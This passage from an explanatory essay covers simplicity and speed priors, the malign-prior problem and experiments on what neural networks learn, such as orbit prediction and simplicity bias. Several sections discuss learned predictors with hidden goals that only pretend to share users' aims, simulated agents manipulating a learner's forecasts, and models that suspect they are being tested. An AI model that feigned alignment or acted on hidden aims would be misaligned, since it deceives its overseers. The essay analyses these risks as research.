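For a 32,000-bit program that takes n² steps, the second term is only 60 after a billion bits. Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors make at most a logarithmic number of errors on any stream that some program computes in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For random processes, they have a guarantee only for the once-charged version. Computers can calculate both priors, unlike Solomonoff's, but not in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues' best general method takes exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for their own.

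### What the charge does to simulated worlds

A program in which evolved agents manipulate the robot's forecasts has to compute the agents' whole history. If that takes 2²⁰⁰ steps, the speed prior penalizes the program by 200 bits. This would matter in a close contest with a quick program that predicts the camera directly, but if Xu's estimates are right, the agents' program is ahead by thousands of bits.

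The penalty on the honest hypothesis may be far larger. In quantum mechanics, the state of n particles with two possible spins is a list of 2ⁿ numbers. An ordinary computer that tracks the whole list needs at least 2ⁿ steps, which adds a penalty of n bits. An exact simulation of the Earth's 10⁵¹ electrons would therefore have a penalty of about 10⁵¹ bits. A program that copied out everything a person senses in a lifetime, about 10¹⁶ bits, would have far more weight. A robot with this prior would never accept exact quantum mechanics as the account of its surroundings, however much evidence physicists collected.

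*Musings on the Speed Prior* argues both for and against penalizing computing time. One argument against is that the central equation of the standard model fits on a page, but its consequences are very slow to compute. Physicists know many quick approximations that give nearly the same results, and there is no sign that nature uses them. The reply is that most of what a learner has to predict may be quick to compute even if fundamental physics isn't. For example, evolution selected brains for saving energy, which usually means saving computation. This is a fair defence of a time penalty for the robot's everyday forecasts, but not for finding the true laws. One could also define the prior on a quantum computer, which can simulate quantum physics much faster. The choice of machine therefore affects which programs count as slow, just as it affects which count as short.

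If exact physics is too slow, the robot's best hypotheses will be clever approximations. Call one of these A. A malign rival, B, simulates a world whose inhabitants invent A, use it to imitate the robot's observations, and then deviate from them at a moment they choose. B takes more computing time than A, so it loses if their descriptions are equally long. But B's description may be shorter, since describing a simple world that produces good scientists could take fewer bits than writing out everything they would discover.

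The outcome then depends on how heavily the prior penalizes computing time. A penalty light enough for the robot to accept a slow quantum simulation is also too light to suppress B, so program length decides. A heavier penalty would suppress B but leave the robot with cruder forecasts. There may be a safe and useful level in between, but finding it by trial and error is dangerous, because B can be detected only when it deviates. One defender of the penalty suggested starting with one so heavy that the robot predicts nothing but coin tosses, then reducing it gradually.

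The same defender was 97% confident that agents in a simulated world would run A at least twice as slowly as the underlying machine could. Under the speed prior, though, running twice as slowly adds only one bit of penalty. Christiano pointed out that even this penalty might disappear if a bug in the simulated physics let the agents run their code directly on the machine.

### A learned predictor with aims of its own

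A cruder way to limit computation is to cap program length and running time, and give every program within the limits the same prior. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* prefers this to the full Solomonoff prior because it is computable and keeps the usual guarantee that the learner's total loss exceeds that of any K-bit predictor within the limits by no more than about K bits.

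Another commenter objected that the time limit usually excludes our own universe, so the method can't work by finding the true laws. Instead, it searches a vast number of programs until one predicts well. That program might itself be a general-purpose learner with a better prior, and nothing in the search prevents such a learner from having goals.

The two disagreed about whether this is likely. The method's defender thought a general learner that had to find the right program for itself would almost never be the shortest way to run that program. The critic answered that even a moderately complicated world can take more bits to describe than a general learner does. Both points matter, because a learner that starts out ignorant makes mistakes while it learns, and these add bits to its total. Suppose the world takes 32,000 bits to describe directly and the learner takes 5,000. If the learner's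 own prior is no better than the original one, it loses about 32,000 bits while learning, so its total is about 37,000, more than the direct description. If its prior is good enough to reduce that loss to 20,000, its total is 25,000, less than the direct description.

The error bound doesn't rule out a learner with goals, just as it didn't rule out Christiano's agents. The critic suggested paying $400 for a post that supplied a counterargument.

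Penalizing computing time might help here, since a program that only pretends to share its users' aims must work out that solving the task serves its real purpose, as well as solve the task. *Musings on the Speed Prior* notes that the program could do this reasoning once and store the answer, so that the only extra work would be looking it up. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* adds that the fastest way to search for an algorithm doesn't generally find the fastest algorithm. A fast search finds one that is easy to reach, as algorithms with short descriptions are. A prior that favours speed could therefore select a fast search procedure that chooses algorithms mainly for simplicity. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* doubts the proof of that argument and holds that favouring speed and simplicity together generally works against deception.

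Penalizing computing time very heavily doesn't solve the problem, because the fastest program for a finite set of examples is often a table of the answers. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of a learner watching spheres bounce in a box, where most spheres hit only their near neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions. A faster program checks only neighbours, so it fails as soon as the spheres mix.

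### Cheap bridge rules

Kosoy has suggested charging for length in the physics and for computation in the bridge rule. This is a way of pricing laws and bridge rules separately, and it suits what each is like. The laws seem to be short but slow to compute, whereas turning a camera's voltages into bits is quick but may take a long list of instructions. Her sketch draws a hypothesis in four steps:

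1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution proportional to 1/n^(1+α), where α is close to zero.
3. Build a *finite automaton* with n states, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. Fill in the table at random.
4. Feed the physics program's output into the automaton, whose own output is the predicted observation stream.

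Very large automata are common under this distribution. With α at 0.01, n is at least a million about 87% of the time. Christiano's agents gain when the message they choose shortens the bridge rule. Kosoy suggests that this advantage disappears if every hypothesis already has ample room for its bridge rule. She expects that two learners in the same world with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions, but she offered this as a theorem to look for.

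Christiano had tried something similar and run into a problem with the program that runs every program. If long bridge rules carry no penalty, the physics can be that program, and the bridge rule can pick out whichever computation fits the record. Kosoy replied that long bridge rules are allowed, but specifying a particular one lowers the hypothesis's probability. A random automaton with m states contains a given n-state automaton with a probability of roughly m⁻ⁿ. For a ten-state automaton inside a million-state one, that is 10⁻⁶⁰, while ten bits of program have a probability of about one in a thousand. Moving the physics into the bridge rule therefore makes a hypothesis much less likely.

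This answers Christiano's objection but seems to weaken the original idea. If particular automata are so improbable, a bridge rule that needs ten more states than another should be less probable by a similar factor, and the simulators' simpler rule would regain its advantage. The proposal might still work if a great many different tables could serve equally well as the honest rule, and the missing theorem would have to show something like this.

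Christiano worries more broadly that bridge rules are only one of several faults in the prior. It also omits the anthropic update and depends on the choice of programming language, and agents need only one such fault to exploit. He gave a significant probability to malign hypotheses outweighing the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy is more optimistic because agents favoured by a bias in the robot's prior will often share that bias. They will then aim at worlds that fit the bias, wasting effort they could have put into imitating the robot's world.

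### Weighting situations by importance

Christiano prefers to have the robot copy the agents' reasoning. If the agents have noticed that certain decisions matter more than others and simulate only the important ones, the robot should notice this too, and care correspondingly more about what it does if it is really facing one of those important decisions.

In the earlier example, the agents won by a thousand to one because they ignored every stream that wasn't worth influencing. *Importance weighting* lets the honest hypotheses ignore those streams too. This raises their weight by a factor of a billion in the situations that matter, so the honest hypotheses win by a million to one.

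The calculation assumes that the robot can recognise an important decision as well as the agents can, although Christiano thinks importance may be hard to specify. The approach must also cover everything else the agents might notice, including mathematical facts they learned while evolving and philosophical mistakes in the robot's prior. Christiano describes the aim as being epistemically competitive with an attacker inside one's own hypotheses. This standard is sensible but isn't yet an algorithm, and a robot that met it might have little need for a carefully chosen prior.

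### Universes that contain the learner

Under all these priors, the robot's hypotheses are still about a world outside it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead puts the prior over universes, each of which describes the robot and its environment together, including how the robot learns. The robot predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and uses both as evidence about which universe it is in.

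The robot's predictions come from a Solomonoff-type prior, which no program can compute, so a list of computable universes would leave out every universe that contains the robot. The paper widens the list with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. The true universe can then be among the robot's hypotheses, even when it contains other agents that are predicting the robot.

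A prior over whole universes favours those whose parts resemble one another, because they have shorter descriptions. Write K(π) for the length of the shortest program for the robot's policy, K(e) for the environment's, and K(π, e) for the two together. The information they share is roughly

I(π : e) = K(π) + K(e) − K(π, e).

Suppose a robot's policy takes a million bits and its environment contains a second robot. If the second robot runs an unrelated program of the same length, the description of the universe has to include both programs. If it runs the same program, the description can include that program once, plus a short instruction to use it twice, which saves nearly a million bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under its prior the policy and the environment always share some information, so the first robot expects from the start that other agents will behave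 somewhat as it does.

This affects what the robot does as well as what it predicts. Suppose two robots each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A robot that thinks the other will match its choice with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates when q is above 5/7. Under a standard analysis, it would defect even against an exact copy, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's.

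The same reasoning could help a robot that suspects it is in a simulation. If it refuses to be manipulated, it can treat that as evidence that its copies refuse too, which would leave simulators little reason to run them. The commenter who wanted to solve the malign prior problem with decision theory needed a link like this between the robot's choice and its chance of being simulated. Whether the link is strong enough depends on what the simulators know about the robot, and the theorem about shared information doesn't establish whether it is.

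The size of the effect also depends on the universal machine. The shared information can't be much greater than K(π), so it shrinks to a few bits on a machine that has the robot's policy among its basic instructions. On that machine, a universe with a second copy of the robot is still simple, but so is a universe with only one robot, so the prior links the robot and its copy only weakly.

### The world as the reference machine

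The choice of universal machine would be less arbitrary if the machine were the world itself. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for environments, such as the Game of Life, that can run any program and in which each small region changes according to the same local rule. An agent in such an environment is a pattern in a finite region. The cells around it carry its inputs and outputs, and its thinking and acting follow from the same local rule.

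Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent can never do everything, because its region limits its memory. They measure the program length of its behaviour on the environment's own machinery, and use this to define *interactivity*:

program length of future behaviour − program length of future behaviour given past behaviour.

Interactivity is high when an agent's behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. It is a goal for an agent that has to keep learning rather than a prior over worlds, though the choice of machine suggests such a prior.

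Suppose the robot measured the length of its hypotheses on a machine whose basic operation was the actual physics of its world. The true laws would then take no bits, and the correct hypothesis would need to specify only starting conditions, a location and a bridge rule. A hypothesis with different laws would need a program, built out of ordinary matter, to emulate them. This would penalize hypotheses about agents in worlds with simpler physics, as well as the clause that doubles the fine-structure constant, which would require emulating a modified universe. It would not penalize hypotheses about simulators who shared the robot's physics, as in Dai's comparison.

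The problem is that the robot would have to know the laws before it could use them to learn the laws. It could start from the best physics available, much as Ebtekar and colleagues let a learner draw on the textbooks it already has. But if that physics were wrong, the prior would penalize the corrected physics by the length of the emulator.

### Does either supply the missing expectation?

Wyeth argues that the Solomonoff prior goes wrong because it doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* supplies part of that assumption. A universe has to account for the robot's actions, so a hypothesis that includes the robot's own program will often be the shortest. But the universe still has to reproduce only one robot's stream of actions and observations. The program that generates the actions needn't run on anything located in the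 simulated physics, and a clause about uniform camera frames adds as little length as before. Hypotheses involving simulators lose little weight, since a simulation that contains a copy of the robot reproduces its actions too.

Lewandowski and colleagues place the agent on physical machinery, but they describe it from outside. Their agent in the Game of Life is made of cells whether or not it knows that cells exist, and its memory is limited by where it is, whatever it believes. For the robot to expect that it runs on physical machinery, its prior would have to give little or no weight to worlds in which nothing physical runs its program. That requires a test for whether anything physical in a world runs the program, and the bridge transform is the most developed candidate.

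## What trained neural networks appear to prefer

Nobody has built a robot that forecasts with any of these priors. Most learning systems in use are neural networks, and their designers never write down a prior for them. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. This method is called *gradient descent*. We can find out only by experiment whether it favours short descriptions of the observations, simple laws or something else.

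### The preference in random weights

A network has a kind of prior even before training. With randomly chosen weights, it is more likely to compute a function from inputs to outputs that many weight settings produce than one that few produce. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* for networks that read seven bits and answer 0 or 1. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸.

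They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the function each setting produced. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers as a string and used a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as a program's probability falls with its length under the Solomonoff prior.

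Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of this bias to test whether it explains why trained networks predict well. They weakened it by drawing the networks' starting weights from a wider range. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training examples, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing. The strongly biased network predicted simple target functions well, while the weakly biased one did much worse on them. Both did badly on very complex targets.

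Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that, as a group, they were still more probable than the simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many with a complexity of 100 bits as with 20. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the two groups are equally probable. If each extra bit divides it by only 2^0.75, the complex group is about a million times as probable as the simple one. In the strongly biased network, the fall in probability closely matched the growth in the number of functions.

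Mingard and colleagues saw similar behaviour in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, though these networks were too large for the full calculation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a preference for structured, compressible functions as a recurring finding about modern networks.

These experiments use a narrower measure of simplicity than program length. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but Lempel-Ziv compression can't shorten them. The experiments apply this measure to the function from a network's inputs to its outputs, ignoring how the network computes it. This resembles observation simplicity, but a function on seven bits doesn't describe a world with laws that could be simple or complicated.

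### The learning coefficient

Simplicity can also be measured from a network's weights. The Bayesian information criterion's penalty of log(n)/2 per adjustable parameter is too high for neural networks, because many changes to their weights don't affect the output. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, replaces half the number of parameters with a *learning coefficient*, λ, which is an effective parameter count. In ordinary statistical models, λ equals half the number of parameters.

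Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this coefficient to the Solomonoff prior M. For n data points drawn independently from a fixed source, they prove that

−log M(data) ≤ n × (average loss of the best weights) + λ log n + smaller terms.

The left side is the total log loss of a learner that predicts with M. The first term on the right is the loss the model would have with its best weights, and the second is roughly the extra loss from having to learn those weights. Suppose a network has a million weights but a learning coefficient of 1,000. After a million data points, the second term is about 20,000 bits, whereas the usual parameter count would give about 10 million.

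The proof constructs a program that imitates Bayesian learning with the model. The program divides the space of possible weights into cells and picks a cell at random according to the model's prior. It uses the weights at the centre of that cell to generate a data point, then moves to a smaller cell inside the first whenever it needs more precision. It generates any given data with a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of what exact Bayesian learning would give. M is a sum over all programs, including this one, so it can do worse than the model by at most a constant.

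This is an upper bound, so a much shorter program might predict the same data. The result also doesn't cover gradient descent. It shows that a Solomonoff predictor would do about as well as a Bayesian learner with the network's weights, not that a trained network resembles a Solomonoff predictor. And λ describes the set of weights that fit the data, not the laws of whatever world produced the data.

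### Predicting planets without the law of gravity

The experiment closest to the choice between observations and laws is by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned the law.

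In one experiment, a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, learned to predict the next position of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million weights. Each solar system had up to ten planets and was written as a list of coordinates at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

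In Newton's physics, a planet's motion follows from its *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test for the law, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small sets of examples whose answers were simple functions of the state, briefly trained a separate copy of the network on each, and checked how it generalised. A network that had organised its knowledge around the state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

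They then trained it to predict the force itself. After it had seen 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

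F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. None resembled Newton's law.

The test was possible to pass, since a very simple method that was given the true state and predicted the force by averaging the two most similar known cases led the same search to Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues also partly addressed the objection that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the strength of the force from positions alone. They included two known forces from each test system in the training data, so that only the effect of distance remained to be learned. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion, but its formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

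Three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did little better in a small version of the test. Each received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, although textbooks in their training data presumably contained the law.

The result doesn't quite show that the network preferred simple observations to simple laws. The training data contained positions and no forces. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse, so even the shortest program for the data might not mention a force, though it would apply one rule to every solar system. They conclude that their network instead behaved as if it had a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks. If they are right, neither measure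 of simplicity describes the network well.

In experiments with the board game Othello, networks that had learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves were then trained to reconstruct the board. They often got the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the networks had kept the distinctions that affected the next move and lost others. Training a network only to predict its next observation doesn't reward it for keeping more than that, unless a fuller model of the world also makes the prediction easier.

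### Changing what the network sees

Later work shows that modest changes to the inputs or training can produce something closer to Newton's law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first examined why the earlier network failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

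Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary continuous coordinates. When a network predicted from its own predictions, small errors built up and could send the predicted planet into the Sun. The researchers therefore added random noise to the past positions during training to make the network more robust. The networks then predicted orbits well, but they still hadn't learned Newton's law in a precise form. Finally, the researchers limited how many past positions the network could use.

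Liu and colleagues scored how closely a weighted sum of the network's internal values matched either the force or the measurements of the ellipse, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Past positions available | Match with the force | Match with the ellipse | Long-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

A network given only two of a planet's past positions can continue the motion in a straight line and then correct for gravity, so it needs something like the force to predict well. A network given a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow the curve, which also copes better with noise. The network that most resembled Newton was therefore the worse predictor, and it resembled him because Liu and colleagues had given it too few positions to fit an ellipse.

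Their test was also easier than the original one because every star had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Finding the force among a network's internal values also doesn't show that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues avoided this kind of test because a network's values can match several descriptions of a world at once.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and changed the training. In one version, the network also had to report each planet's *angular momentum*, a measure of its orbital motion that stays constant. This extra task was not used to make forecasts, yet across three training runs the average squared error of long forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14, in squared units of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

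Another version measured positions relative to the star and trained the network to predict changes in its own internal description of each planet. After brief training on 25 known forces per orbit, it scored 0.54 for the direction of its predicted forces, compared with 0.34 for the plain network, where 1 means every direction is correct. That is still far from a law of gravity, and it comes from a single training run. Again, the best forecaster was a different network, with less than half the position error of the one with the best force directions.

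*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) concludes that models with no built-in physical structure cannot infer the true dynamics from trajectories alone. Adding a little general structure, such as a separate term for lost energy, lets the data determine the rest.

In all these orbit experiments, people supplied the preference for laws through the inputs, the extra tasks or the design of the network. They also supplied the bridge rule by giving the networks coordinates on a map of the solar system, often with the Sun at the centre, so the networks never had to work out where they were observing from. A closer test of the two measures would be to show a network the planets as they appear from a moving Earth and check whether it finds the Sun-centred model and its own position in it.

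### Are large models approximating universal induction?

The networks trained on orbits are small and specialised. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, given the information they already have. They offer several kinds of evidence, which they call preliminary.

Work from 2024 proves that in wide networks, an unusually large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Someone who tried random weights until a network fit the data would therefore tend to find one of these simpler functions. Narrow networks aren't the same as short programs, but they can represent small circuits. Adding memory, or letting a transformer write out intermediate steps, brings a network closer to a universal machine.

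Other evidence comes from large language models, which after training can pick up a new pattern from examples in a single prompt, without any change to their weights. Some researchers argue that this resembles Bayesian inference or even Solomonoff's method. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs run with a time limit, to teach it to predict like a Solomonoff predictor. Such networks also predict well on inputs they haven't seen. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, by the no-free-lunch argument, the artificial data can't fully explain this, so the networks must already have had a suitable bias.

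The main objection is that gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error, rather than searching over programs, so it can miss a very short program if nothing nearby is partly right. Suppose the task is to say whether five particular bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones. The program is short, but in random strings any four of the five bits give no information about the answer, so finding four doesn't reduce the error. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which studies such tasks, identifies this lack of intermediate steps as the key obstacle. It also cites a result that the extreme simplicity bias of transformers can make them fail to learn from noisy data.

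There are two partial replies. In Mingard and colleagues' small networks, gradient descent found functions of roughly the complexity expected from random weights that fit the data, so the search method seems to have preserved the bias in the weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, a common practice in training, is already a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. But this helps only if training finds the smallest weights that fit. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is unclear whether practical methods minimise a related measure of the weights, and whether the bias extends to all short programs.

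The evidence therefore supports a bias towards some kinds of simple function, but it doesn't establish that large models weight all programs by length. The looser claim, that they approximate Solomonoff's method, is hard to test because, as Sterkenburg objects, almost any computable method can count as an approximation of it. Arguments that depend on the exact weights of very short programs, such as those about malign priors, can't be applied to these models without further evidence.

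### Suspecting a test

Developers routinely measure whether AI systems think they are being tested, which is a judgement about the systems' own situation. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe Claude models that sometimes say during a test that they suspect they are being tested.

Ordinary evidence can explain why a model suspects it is being tested, even though the suspicion resembles the self-location problem of a robot that wonders whether it is in a simulation. Developers test models heavily, and people write about those tests in papers and online discussions that can end up in training data. Test scenarios also tend to have recognisable features, such as a convenient opportunity to misbehave. Suppose that only one in a hundred of a model's tasks is a test, but that a suspicious arrangement of files is a thousand times as common in tests as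 in real work. When the model finds that arrangement, Bayes' rule gives odds of 1,000 to 99 that the task is a test, a probability of about 91%. The calculation uses only how often tests and such file arrangements occur in our world.

A model that says it suspects a test while being tested is right. To tell whether a model is too suspicious, one would need to know how often it suspects a test during real use. A prior over universes could matter only if the suspicion remained after accounting for what the model knows about how common tests are and what they look like.
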